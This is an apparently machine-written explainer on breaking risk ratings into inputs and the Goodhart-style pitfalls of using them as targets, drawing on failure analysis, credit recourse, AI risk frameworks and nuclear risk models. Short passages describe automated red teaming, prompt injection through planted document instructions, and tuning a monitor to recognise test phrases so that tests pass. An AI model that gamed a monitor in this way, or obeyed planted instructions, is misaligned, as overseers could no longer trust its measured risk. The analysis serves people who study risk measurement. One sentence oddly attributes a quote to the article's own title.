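# Using a Decomposed Risk Rating as a Target for Reducing Deployment Risk

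## What it means to break a risk rating into inputs and act on it

A risk rating is a number, grade or word for how much harm to expect from a system in a given use. Engineers rate the ways a machine can fail, security teams rate software flaws, banks rate their loans, and since 2023 some AI companies have rated the dangers of their own models. Most of these ratings rest on smaller judgements about how likely a failure is, how bad it would be and how likely someone is to catch it. If the people who issue the rating also publish those judgements, a team that runs the system can pick one it can change and try to make the system safer that way. This sometimes works, but sometimes the rating improves while the amount of harm stays the same, and the team can rarely tell from the published figures alone which has happened.

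An *input* is a quantity or judgement that people use to build a rating, and the *combination rule* is how they turn the inputs into the rating. Together, the inputs and the rule are the rating's *decomposition*. *Sensitivity* is how much the rating changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. A *mitigation* is a measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a system without changing its capabilities, and *residual risk* is the risk that remains after mitigations. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards institute is now revising, describes risk as a function of two inputs, the likelihood of an event and the magnitude of the harm if it occurs. It does not specify the function, although the choice of function can change the rating considerably.

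### Combination rules

In a sum, each input adds its own amount, usually multiplied by a weight. Simple credit scores work this way. Raising an input by one point changes the total by the same amount whatever the other inputs are, and a strong input can make up for a weak one.

FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page of the US emergency management agency, gives Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence as a widely used approach. Because the inputs are multiplied, a zero in any of them makes the whole rating zero, and the value of improving one depends on the size of the others. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) endorsed treating risk as some function of threat, vulnerability and consequences as a suitable way to break it into components, which leaves open whether they should be multiplied.

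A third possibility is to use the worst input score as the rating. If a system scores 4 out of 5 for misuse risk and 3 for privacy risk, the rating is 4, and reducing privacy risk won't lower it. Reducing misuse risk lowers the rating only until misuse also scores 3.

Lookup tables are common where people have rough judgements and no good numbers. Raters sort likelihood and severity into bands and read the rating from the cell where the two meet. An input can therefore improve a lot within its band without changing the rating, and then a tiny further improvement changes it. The table can also rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose the bands divide at a 50% yearly chance and at $50,000 of damage. A hazard with a 45% chance of doing $45,000 of damage is low on both scales, though its expected damage is $20,250 a year. A hazard with a 90% chance of doing $10,000 of damage is high on likelihood,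 so it gets a worse rating, though its expected damage is only $9,000 a year. The public-health paper *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* examines a warning by the risk analyst Tony Cox that these tables can do worse than random choice when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Its search of the public-health literature found that few people had acted on the warning.

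Some ratings involve no arithmetic. The raters instead write an argument, for example that the risk is low because the model cannot carry out a certain attack unaided and monitoring would catch it if it tried. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, rates misalignment risk (the risk from a model pursuing aims or using means that its developers and users did not intend) broadly in this way. Testing the sensitivity of such a rating means asking whether the conclusion still holds if one claim fails. It may still hold, with less support, if either claim would be enough alone, but the argument fails if the conclusion needs both.

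### A worked example

Take an invented deployment. A company runs an AI assistant for 10,000 sessions a month. In 1% of sessions a user makes a harmful attempt, say to obtain working malware. Of these attempts 20% succeed, and the company's monitoring misses 50% of the successes. The rating is the expected number of uncaught harms a month:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 10

(This treats all harms as equally bad. If they differ, the product needs one more factor for severity.)

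Halving any one of the three inputs (the share of attempts, the success rate, or the share that monitoring misses) gives 5. Whatever the starting numbers, changing one factor by a given proportion changes the product by the same proportion, so the team can't use the product alone to decide which input to work on.

Measuring sensitivity per percentage point is misleading. Cutting the attempt share by one point removes 10 harms, compared with 0.5 for the success rate and 0.2 for the uncaught share. This makes attempts look fifty times as important as monitoring, but one point is the entire attempt share, and no realistic measure would prevent every attempt.

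The team can rank the options by how much it can change each input. For example, better monitoring could cut the uncaught share to 10%, while checks on new accounts could cut attempts only from 1% of sessions to 0.8%.

| Change | Attempts | Successes | Uncaught harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Halve the attempt share | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Halve the success rate | 100 | 10 | 5 |
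| Halve the uncaught share | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Cut the uncaught share to 10% | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Cut the attempt share to 0.8% | 80 | 16 | 8 |

Monitoring removes eight harms and account checks remove two, so monitoring is better value unless it costs more than four times as much as account checks. This information comes from people who know what monitoring can do and what it costs, not from the decomposition.

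### When inputs depend on each other

The calculation above assumed that monitoring misses 50% of successful attempts, but teams may well measure the miss rate across all attempts instead. Suppose the company planted 100 test attempts, found that monitoring missed 50 of them, and put 50% into the product. People skilled enough to get past the assistant's refusals may also be good at hiding what they are doing. If monitoring misses 70% of the 20 successful attempts and 36 of the 80 failed ones, the overall miss rate is still 50%. The rating is then 10, although 14 attempts succeed undetected.

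The product rule misses four harms because success and going uncaught are not independent. Among attempts, the chance of success is 0.20 and the chance of going uncaught is 0.50, which multiply to 0.10, but the chance of both together is 0.14. The difference of 0.04 is the covariance, and over 100 attempts it amounts to four harms. This error can change decisions between systems as well as within one. A second deployment with 12 expected harms and no such dependence would look worse than the first under the product rule, which gives the first 10, but it would be safer because the first actually has 14.

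Cox (2008) made this complaint about the formula threat × vulnerability × consequence as US agencies applied it to terrorism. The product does not adjust for correlations among its components, and the resulting risks cannot simply be added up, so it can be a poor guide to allocating protective spending. One repair is to define each input conditionally on the one before it. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007) describe security risk assessment this way, using the likelihood of attack, the likelihood of success given an attack, and the consequences given success. They also read the multiplication sign in the formula as a Cartesian product, meaning all the combinations of threat, vulnerability and consequence, rather than as a multiplication of three numbers. With conditional inputs, the session example gives the correct result, 100 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 14.

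Conditional inputs make the estimate correct for today's system, but changing one input may also change another. In the earlier example with 10 uncaught harms, suppose the team adds a filter that blocks half of the successful attempts. The success rate falls to 10%, and with the uncaught share held at 50%, the product predicts 5 harms. But if the filter stops only crude attacks, the same ten that monitoring was already catching, then the ten remaining successes all go uncaught. The uncaught share rises to 100%, and there are still 10 harms. If the team updates only the success rate instead of measuring both inputs again, it will report a 50% improvement that didn't happen.

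The inputs also depend on one another because attackers respond to defences. McGill and colleagues point out that human adversaries choose targets and methods based on the risk, reward and opportunity they perceive. Better monitoring might reduce attempts, or it might push determined users towards methods the monitors miss.

Overlap also undermines the common practice of ranking possible measures and buying from the top of the list until the money runs out. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) showed that when measures have uncertain but correlated effects, this practice is inconsistent with choosing the set that reduces risk most. Suppose the improved monitor alone removes eight harms, a rival monitor alone removes seven, and account checks alone remove two. With money for two measures, the ranking selects both monitors. If the rival catches nothing that the improved monitor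 misses, buying it removes no further harms, and two remain. The improved monitor and the account checks together leave slightly fewer, 10,000 × 0.008 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 1.6.

### Contribution, score change and harm reduction

People who ask which input matters may be asking which input accounts for most of the current rating (*contribution*), which available action would change the rating (*score change*), or which available action would reduce the harm that occurs (*harm reduction*).

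If a rating is a sum, each input contributes a share, and the shares add to 100%. A product can't be divided this way. Removing all attempts would eliminate the ten harms, but so would removing all successes or having perfect monitoring, so the three inputs would account for 300% of the total. Nuclear engineers have formal importance measures for this problem. Even a good measure of contribution, though, describes the present system and doesn't show what anyone could do about it, because an input can dominate a rating and still be impossible to change.

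Credit scoring helps show the difference between changing a score and reducing harm, because the lender's score and the borrower's ability to repay are plainly separate. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) define *recourse* as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that the person can act on. People can act on their income but can't lower their age, and some inputs can move only one way, as when a person gains a doctorate. For a refused applicant with inputs x and a model f, the method searches for the feasible action a that minimises a cost function subject to f(x + a) = +1, which means approval. If no feasible action meets this condition, the person has no recourse. Repeating the search gives a *flipset*, a list of alternative changes that would each lead to approval, such as cutting the number of credit cards from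 five to three.

Whether recourse exists depends on choices by the model's builders. A person may have it at one approval threshold and lose it at a stricter one. In one of the authors' demonstrations, on data from 30,000 credit-card customers, some people had no way to get approved because the model used an input for whether they had ever defaulted. The authors suggest that a lender could replace it with an input for recent default, which good behaviour can eventually clear. The same applies to risk ratings. If mitigations can't change any of a rating's inputs, a team may do excellent work without changing the rating.

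Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that advice aimed only at changing the score can do harm, because a borrower who is likely to default may follow it and be approved without becoming better able to repay. In one of their own flipsets, the changes listed for a 28-year-old applicant include going from no payments 60 to 89 days late to one. Presumably the model had picked up some accident of the data. Nobody would recommend paying late to become creditworthy, but a search based only on the score doesn't rule it out. They propose filtering the list to keep the actions that probably improve the true outcome as well, which requires evidence that the score doesn't contain.

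Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, found a separate problem with the definition of sensitivity: it changes one input while holding the others fixed, even when the inputs affect each other. Their example is a lender that approves a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. With the other input fixed, the applicant needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so each extra dollar of pay adds one dollar directly and another $1.50 through savings. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, because it increases the balance to $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. Ordinary sensitivity analysis put the required raise at $25,000, two and a half times the actual amount. It can also overstate the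 benefit of a change. A rice grower whose model favours higher ground may move the paddy uphill, but the temperature drops with altitude and the predicted yield may stay the same.

Karimi and colleagues show that an action chosen by holding the other inputs fixed will, in general, produce the expected inputs only if the inputs the person changes don't affect any others. The filter above fails this condition. They propose choosing actions by tracing their effects through a causal model instead, which requires knowing the equations that link the inputs and having no hidden common causes. Those requirements are demanding for AI deployments, and even when they are met, the result is still the model's prediction. The method finds the way to get the loan with the least effort, but it doesn't address whether the borrower then repays.

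*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes two ways people can adapt to a decision rule. *Gaming* changes the prediction but not the true outcome, while *improvement* makes the true outcome better. The paper formally measures improvement as the average outcome after people adapt minus the average before. In its example, a software company favours job applicants with many open-source contributions. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers. But if good programmers merely tend to contribute more, applicants will make more contributions without becoming more skilled. Past data on contributions and skill could look the same in either case.

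In the session example, a team could lower the uncaught share in tests by tuning its monitor to recognise phrases from the test attempts, but this wouldn't help it catch real attacks. Hiring more reviewers might lower the share by the same amount and also catch more real attacks. Both changes would enter the rating as the same fall, from 50% to, say, 30%.

Miller and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in the following sense. Suppose a procedure, given data and the costs of people's actions, always found a decision rule that encourages improvement whenever one exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, anyone who knew which variables were causally linked could use that procedure to find the direction of every link, running it once per link. Observational data do not in general reveal those directions, so designing good incentives requires causal knowledge from some other source.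 Miller and colleagues add that this does not rule out good incentives in principle, but that attempts to design them without causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes approaches that get this knowledge from indirect experiments while a rule is in use, or by treating successive published rules as natural experiments, though both are limited to regression problems. A deployment team can test a mitigation more directly by switching it on in half of its sessions and comparing the two halves.

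A good target need not consist only of causes of harm. Miller and colleagues give an example in which X causes the outcome Y, Y causes Z, and the decision rule uses only Z. Although Z has no effect on Y, people will still improve Y if changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone. School exams work similarly. A mark does not cause knowledge, but where studying is easier than cheating, students who want the mark will learn something. For risk ratings, this suggests, but does not show, that a weak indicator can still be a useful target when it is hard to fake, for instance because outsiders hold the test attempts and change them often.

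When a rating's inputs are easy to fake, one should expect *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to lose its link to what it measures once people are rewarded for moving it. *Strategic Classification* (2015), which models a two-move game between the person who sets a rule and the person subject to it, presents gaming as a consequence of that law and notes that credit-scoring rules are often kept secret for fear of gaming. Publishing a rating's decomposition carries the same risk, since a team can use the details that show what to fix to work out what to fake. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) want summary scores to show how each metric contributed. They also want a risk metric to be monotonic, so that an improvement in the model shows up in the score. For a target, it matters more that the score improves only when the system does, which monotonicity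 in their sense doesn't guarantee.

### Reporting and gating

How hard people try to change a rating depends on what follows from it. A *reporting rating* informs people but triggers no required decision. A *gating rating* permits, forbids or places conditions on an action once it crosses a set threshold. Piorkowski and colleagues describe an example of each. New York City requires independent bias audits of AI tools used in hiring and promotion, and employers must post the results, but the law sets no pass mark, so a poor result does not by itself bar an employer from using the tool. US law caps the yearly energy use of refrigerators by capacity, and a model over the cap fails the standard. NIST says development and deployment of an AI system should stop where its risks are unacceptable, which is a gate in principle, but its framework prescribes no risk tolerance and mostly leaves organisations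 to find or set the threshold.

People can ignore a report more easily than a gate, but a gate gives the team a reason to favor inputs that lower the rating. Suppose the company in the example forbids deployment above 6 uncaught harms a month. If the rating is 10, the team must either reduce the uncaught share from 50% to 30% or reconsider its 50% estimate. If that estimate came from 20 successful test attacks, of which monitoring missed 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%, which puts the rating between 5.4 and 14.6. The team could argue for the lower end without lying, and it has more reason to do so when a launch depends on the rating than when the rating is only reported.

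A gate also distorts effort by rewarding teams only for crossing the threshold. A team gains a lot by lowering its rating from 6.1 to 5.9 but nothing by lowering it further to 3, though the second reduction prevents far more harm. The gate discourages thorough testing too, because a valuable discovery can move a team further from launching. If a tester finds a better attack that raises the measured success rate from 20% to 30%, the rating rises from 10 to 15 even though the deployment is no more dangerous than before.

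These pressures are strongest when the people who want the permission also supply the inputs. Piorkowski and colleagues note that an assessment by the organisation that built a system is cheaper than an outside one, but raises problems of objectivity and conflict of interest. Outside assessors are more independent, but using them carries some risk of leaking proprietary information. A refrigerator's energy use is easy to check because a laboratory can plug it in and read the meter. The uncaught share in the session example is much harder to check because nobody saw the uncaught attempts. The figure has to come from tests, which are usually designed by the team that wants to deploy.

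## Multiplied and weighted scores, from failure analysis to AI deployments

Engineers scored the inputs to their own risk ratings long before anyone rated an AI model. In failure mode and effects analysis, which car makers and many other manufacturers use, a team lists the ways a part or production step can fail and gives each one three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the cause arises. Detection is scored in reverse, so a 10 means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the fault. The team multiplies the three scores into a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000, works on the failures with the highest numbers, and scores them again after each fix.

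Suppose a pump has a seal that can leak, with scores of 8 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 6 for detection, which multiply to 240. A better seal material would lower occurrence to 2 and the product to 96. A leak test at the end of the production line would instead lower detection to 2 and the product to 80. The leak test therefore looks like the better fix, although the factory would make just as many bad seals and depend on the test to find them. Severity rarely changes without a redesign, because a leak does the same damage however often it happens. That leaves occurrence and detection, and detection is probably cheaper to change. The team can also calculate the product without measuring anything. It could base the new detection score on a trial of the leak test with seals that have known faults, or it could simply agree that the score is now 2.

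### Why multiplying ranks is unsound

A failure that could kill someone, but is rare and usually caught, might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. A minor annoyance that happens more often and is harder to catch might score 3 × 4 × 5 = 60. Because the totals are equal, the team has no reason under this method to deal with the lethal failure first. There are 24 combinations of scores that multiply to 60. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible totals, and none of them lies between 900 and 1,000.

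In 2003 the reliability engineer John Bowles raised a more basic objection than the ties and gaps, which is that the scores are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but multiplication treats it as twice as bad, which nobody has shown. Suppose the manual's writers had numbered the four lowest occurrence grades 1, 3, 3.5 and 4 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The grades would still be in the right order and would describe the same failure rates. But the lethal failure would now score 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 while the annoyance stayed at 60, so the tie between them was a result of how the grades were numbered.

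The distortion can be large, because failure rates vary over several orders of magnitude and the scale has only ten steps. If rank 4 means one failure in 1,000 parts and rank 2 means one in 100,000, a fix that moves a fault from 4 to 2 prevents 99% of the failures but only halves the risk priority number. In the earlier session example, halving any factor halved the expected harm because the factors were measured rates, but the same isn't true of ranks.

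Cox made a related complaint in 2008 about risk matrices, the lookup tables of likelihood against severity. Besides putting some hazards in the wrong order, a matrix can put very different risks in the same cell. Suppose one band of likelihood runs from 20% to 40% and one band of damage from $20,000 to $40,000. A 21% chance of losing $21,000 has an expected cost of $4,410. A 39% chance of losing $39,000 costs $15,210 in expectation, over three times as much, and gets the same rating. Cox concluded that organisations can't allocate money well from such categories alone. (Software vulnerability scores, which also combine ranked inputs, share some of these problems.)

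### The action priority table

In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with a lookup table. The table assigns an action priority of high, medium or low to each combination of severity, occurrence and detection scores. Multiplication had treated the three scores as equally important, whereas the handbook puts most emphasis on severity, then occurrence, then detection, so preventing a fault generally counts for more than catching it. The team must find an action or document why the existing controls are good enough if the priority is high, should do so if it is medium, and may do so if it is low.

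The table relies only on the order of the ranks, which is the only information ranks contain. The people who designed it could decide how urgent each region of the table was without being bound by a product. Switching to the table also ends the common practice of requiring action when the product exceeds a cutoff, such as 100. A team whose ranks of 7, 5 and 3 multiply to 105 can get under that cutoff by arguing that one of them is a point too high.

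Like any lookup table, this one loses resolution. It sorts a thousand combinations into three grades, so a team can't use it to choose between two failures that are both high. People can still argue about the boundaries between bands, though less than before. The handbook also still has the same people assign the same kinds of score before and after their own fix, whether or not they have tested it. This is the part of the old method that matters most when the rating is used as a target.

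### Multiplied ranks in AI risk assessment

Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, suggest a formula for organisations that deploy AI which closely resembles the risk priority number:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

All three inputs run from 1 to 5. Control effectiveness plays roughly the same role as detection in failure analysis, but its effect is more extreme. Raising it from 3 to 4 halves the score, and raising it to 5 brings the score to zero. A hazard with the highest likelihood and impact therefore scores 0 if the team rates its controls 5, which is lower than the 0.2 for the rarest and mildest hazard with controls rated 4.

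Their main proposal is to base the ranks on a list of 64 factors that someone can check, instead of the open question "how likely is this?" The factors include how sensitive the data are, how many people the system affects and whether bias incidents have happened before. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and goes up by one for each relevant factor. A risk of exposing sensitive data with three impact factors (many users, very sensitive data, very valuable data) gets an impact of at least 4. This should make it harder to argue a rating down, and some of the factors look like reasonable targets. A company that stops giving medical records to its assistant removes a factor and also reduces what can leak. Others are weaker targets, such as "documentation depth", a likelihood factor, because a team can write more documentation without making the system any less likely to fail.

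The 64 factors cover likelihood and impact but not control effectiveness, so that rating still rests on judgement even though it can bring the whole score to zero. Murphy and Matthews say that some overlap between the likelihood and impact factors does little harm because their scoring is additive, but it is additive only within each rating. The formula then multiplies the ratings, so a single fact that raises both likelihood and impact from 3 to 4 raises their product from 9 to 16. They do not report testing the scores against outcomes, and they say that whether the framework reduces incidents still needs systematic evaluation.

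### CORTEX

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, sorted more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents into 29 kinds of vulnerability and scored each kind. They multiply a likelihood L and an impact I, both on a scale up to 5, and rescale the product so that it runs from 0 to 1. They then pass it through a curve and add five further inputs, which they call modifiers:

U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25)

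score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

C is the sensitivity of the setting, G the level of governance that applies, T the technical exposure, E the exposure to the public and R the residual risk after safeguards. For a general-purpose public chatbot the authors set these at 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60. Together they contribute 0.4375 to every score, whatever the vulnerability. With impact at 4, likelihood has this effect:

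| Likelihood | U | Score | Change from one step lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.438 | – |
| 1 | 0.381 | 0.571 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.617 | 0.653 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.763 | 0.705 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 0.853 | 0.736 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.909 | 0.756 | 0.020 |

The curve flattens as it rises, although Muhammad and colleagues say it makes combinations of high likelihood and high impact escalate disproportionately. The step from 4 to 5 is worth about a seventh of the step from 0 to 1, so a team that reduces a common and severe problem gets the least credit for it. Muhammad and colleagues recommend a steeper curve where people tolerate little risk, as in healthcare, but replacing the 3 in the exponent with a 5 shrinks the top step further, to 0.008.

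The fixed contribution from the modifiers also narrows the differences between vulnerabilities. Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) has a U of 0.513, and adversarial use of AI across the infrastructure lifecycle has a U of 0.213. Their final scores are 0.617 and 0.512, so the gap shrinks from 0.300 to 0.105, because U has a weight of 0.35 and everything else is identical. With these modifiers, every score lies between 0.438 and 0.770. The "critical" band starts at 0.85, so no vulnerability of a general-purpose chatbot can reach it, however common and harmful it is. Two vulnerabilities with a likelihood of zero are rated "low" because the "minimal" band covers only scores below 0.30.

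Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that the model reads, has a likelihood of 5, an impact of 4 and a score of 0.756, which is "high". To get the score below the 0.70 boundary through likelihood alone, a team would have to lower the likelihood from 5 to 2. But likelihood is a rank based on how many incidents of that kind appear in a public database, so it would stay at 5 even if a company blocked every prompt injection in its own product.

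The team can change technical exposure and residual risk. If it lowers both to the bottom of the paper's ranges for general-purpose systems, 0.5 and 0.4, the score falls by 0.04 to 0.716, which is still "high". The paper gives higher values of G, the governance score, to systems under stricter oversight, including those whose policies have passed an external audit. Raising G from 0.75 to 0.95 for this reason adds 0.03 to the score, which cancels most of that reduction. It makes some sense to read G as a sign that the stakes are high, but a team that used the score as a target would have a reason to avoid the audit.

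The choice of use has a larger effect. With the authors' default modifiers for a diagnostic assistant in healthcare, the same prompt-injection vulnerability scores 0.881, or "critical". Keeping a general chatbot out of diagnosis therefore keeps the score 0.125 lower, three times the reduction from the best available safeguards, and it plausibly does prevent harm.

The paper's account of sensitivity is a poor guide to which controls to strengthen, though Muhammad and colleagues suggest using it that way. They report that prompt injection is sensitive to technical exposure and residual risk, while discriminatory outcomes are insensitive to all the modifiers. The published formula can't produce those differences, because it is a weighted sum in which a change in R moves all 29 scores by the same amount. Muhammad and colleagues also write that lowering R from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score for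 missing audit trails by 0.02 to 0.03, but under the formula that change lowers the score by 0.0075.

The authors do run simulations, drawing 1,000 random values of the inputs for each of ten vulnerabilities, and find stable scores, with standard deviations of about 0.011 to 0.015. But they chose how much the inputs would vary, and the spreads they assumed for the five modifiers would by themselves produce a standard deviation of about 0.010. The simulations check the arithmetic but can't show whether a vulnerability with a higher score causes more harm. The paper doesn't compare scores with later incidents. The authors acknowledge that underreporting affects the incident databases, that impact scores rely on expert judgement, and that a single number for residual risk is a narrow way to represent safeguards.

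### Chosen weights in CART

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, score individual failures instead of kinds of vulnerability. The failures come from automated red teaming, in which one AI model attacks another to find its weaknesses. A Challenger model writes a test, the Target responds, and a Judge model decides whether the Target failed. Later tests concentrate on the areas where earlier ones found failures. For each failure the Judge grades severity, blast radius (how far the damage would spread) and reproducibility from 1 to 5, and gives its own confidence from 0 to 1. In the experiments the score was:

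0.35 × severity + 0.25 × blast radius + 0.20 × reproducibility + 0.20 × (5 × confidence)

A failure that scores 4.2 or more is a P0, the most urgent class. P1 starts at 3.2 and P2 at 2.0, and anything lower is P3. The paper describes these values as "not prescribed by the framework" and as one possible risk policy. It suggests that a consumer product might give more weight to severity and an enterprise system more to blast radius.

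The choice can reverse the order of work. Here are two invented failures, scored with the weights from the experiments and then with weights of 0.60, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15, which favour severity:

| Failure | Severity | Blast radius | Reproducibility | Confidence | Experiment weights | Severity-heavy weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 3.10 (P2) | 3.93 (P1) |
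| B | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.9 | 3.85 (P1) | 3.13 (P2) |

The two sets of weights reflect different views about whether one grave failure is worse than a mild one that spreads. Testing can't settle that question, and neither set is mistaken. But a team that picks its weights after seeing the findings can pick which findings are urgent, so it should choose the weights beforehand.

Confidence is odd to include in the sum, since it describes the Judge and not the failure. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.5 to the score, more than a full point of severity does. A possible catastrophe ranks lower when the Judge is unsure about it, though one might want a person to look at it sooner. Independent reviews of the Judge's work agreed well on whether the Target had failed, but Zhang and colleagues found the calibration of the risk scores less stable. The risk scores, which set the priorities, are therefore weaker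 evidence than the yes-or-no verdicts.

CART's score has no term for how often a failure would occur in use. The authors say their results describe what the tests discover and do not estimate failure rates in deployment, because the method deliberately searches where failures are easy to find. If a team rescores after a fix, a fresh adaptive run will move on to other weaknesses, so the average score could go up even though the fix worked. Rerunning the saved failures gives a fairer comparison, though the team can then tune its system to those cases. CART looks most useful for deciding which discovered failure to examine next, and less useful for estimating how much risk remains.

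### The weighted rating of AI safety frameworks

Weights matter in a different way when a document is being scored. Twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, policies that describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored these documents for the organisation SaferAI against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

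The authors also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion. From this one can work out how much a typical company could add to its total by copying its peers in one dimension:

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Possible gain in overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 13.8 points |
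| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 8.3 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 7.8 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 5.5 points |

The median company, and each of the twelve individually, would gain the most from improving governance. Google DeepMind scores 12% on governance. If it matched the ceiling in that area and changed nothing else, its overall score would rise from 20% to about 36%, ahead of Anthropic.

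Among the single criteria, a board-level risk committee and a dedicated executive risk officer are obvious candidates. OpenAI and Naver score 90% on the committee, and no other company scores above 25%. For the risk officer, the median score is 0% and the best is 75%. How much either would add to a company's overall score depends on the criterion's weight, which the authors set by how important they think it is. If a criterion made up 2% of the total, going from 0% to 90% on it would add 1.8 points.

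A risk officer with the standing to delay a launch might well prevent harm, and so might a board committee that asks hard questions. But Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether a company's framework contains commitments, not how good those commitments are. A company could get a good mark for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything. It could also fail to do what it promised. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (the usual public summary of a model's tests and limits), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

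The score can also fall while practice stays the same. When Google DeepMind revised its framework, it replaced the names of three oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function" and lost marks for it. The authors accept that such edits may not reflect any change inside a company, but note that outsiders can't tell without an explanation.

The easiest way for a company to raise its score, then, is to write firmer and more detailed governance commitments. The work that reduces risk most could be quite different. Mitigations for loss of control, where people can no longer restrain an AI system, have a median score of only 6%. The authors think this may reflect the lack of known methods. A company could research that problem for years and barely raise its score, since the criteria reward commitments in a framework, not research findings.

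The paper does not test whether companies with higher scores cause fewer incidents. It claims only that closing the gap could substantially improve safety if better frameworks go along with lower risk. Other raters, who look at a wider range of evidence, rank the companies differently. Meta scores 21% here, just above Google DeepMind's 20%, while AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Enforcement may lead companies to follow their frameworks more closely. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep firm commitments but also a reason to write vaguer ones.

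### CENTRY's three-part sum

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, start from a sounder quantity than a rank. They define risk as expected harm over a period. Amounts of expected harm can sensibly be added, and the authors split the total into parts for the datasets (D), the hardware (H) and the models or algorithms (M):

R ≈ R(D) + R(H) + R(M)

Nobody observes these parts directly. CENTRY uses a statistical model to predict how a deployed AI system will interact with its surroundings, then compares the prediction with what happens. When the two differ, it estimates which component's hidden risk level would best explain the difference. The system can then change how it uses data, hardware or models to keep each part within a set budget.

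*Using a Decomposed Risk Rating as a Target for Reducing Deployment Risk* states that the sum is "not a claim that the three components are causally independent", and that behaviour alone may not reveal how much each one contributes. When components interact, the rating and calibration procedure determines how their joint effect is assigned. Suppose an assistant causes 10 units of expected harm because the model obeys instructions that someone planted in its documents. The procedure might assign 6 units to the data and 4 to the model, but either removing the planted text or making the model ignore it would prevent all 10. The split is an accounting convention and doesn't predict how much harm a fix would prevent.

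A team can still use the sum to decide where to look. If the part for data rises sharply in the week after someone adds a new document collection, that collection is a sensible place to start. The budgets can serve as alarms in the same way. But to choose between cleaning the documents and replacing the model, the team has to try each change and count the harms independently of CENTRY, because a fall in CENTRY's estimate might only reflect a change in how the statistical model fits the same behaviour.

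The sum also leaves out much of what a deploying team controls. Banerjee and Raju say that other sources of risk, namely deployment context, human oversight and external tools, could be added as components, and they call the three-part version a first approximation. A company that rents its model from another firm may have no say over the training data, the hardware or the algorithm, but it can decide who gets access, which tools the assistant may use and when a person reviews its work. The paper's mathematical guarantees, such as those on keeping within a risk budget, hold under stated assumptions. None of the seven contributions it lists is a comparison of the estimates with harm in a real deployment.

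## Nuclear plant risk models and their measures of importance

Nuclear engineers also multiply inputs, but theirs are probabilities and yearly frequencies instead of ranks from 1 to 10, so the product has a meaning. Their method, *probabilistic risk assessment*, models a plant's equipment and its operators' actions together to estimate how often the reactor's fuel would overheat and suffer serious damage. They also have formal measures of how much each part matters to that estimate. A part's importance can differ depending on whether the engineers want to improve the plant or keep it from getting worse.

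### From initiating events to core damage frequency

Analysts begin with a list of *initiating events*, such as a broken pipe, a fire or the loss of power from the grid, and estimate how often each happens in a year. For each event they draw an *event tree*, which branches into success and failure at every safety function the plant then needs, such as stopping the nuclear reaction or cooling the core. Each path is a possible sequence of events that ends with either a safe reactor or a damaged core.

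The analysts find the chance of a failure branch by drawing a *fault tree* for the system involved. They start from the system's failure and work backwards to the faults that could cause it, such as a pump that doesn't start, a stuck valve or an operator who forgets a step. The tree joins these faults with OR gates, where any one fault is enough, and AND gates, where all of them must happen.

The frequency of a sequence is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the chance of each branch along the path. *Core damage frequency* is the total frequency, per reactor per year, of all sequences that damage the core. An extended version of the model also gives the *large early release frequency*, which is the frequency of accidents where a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate.

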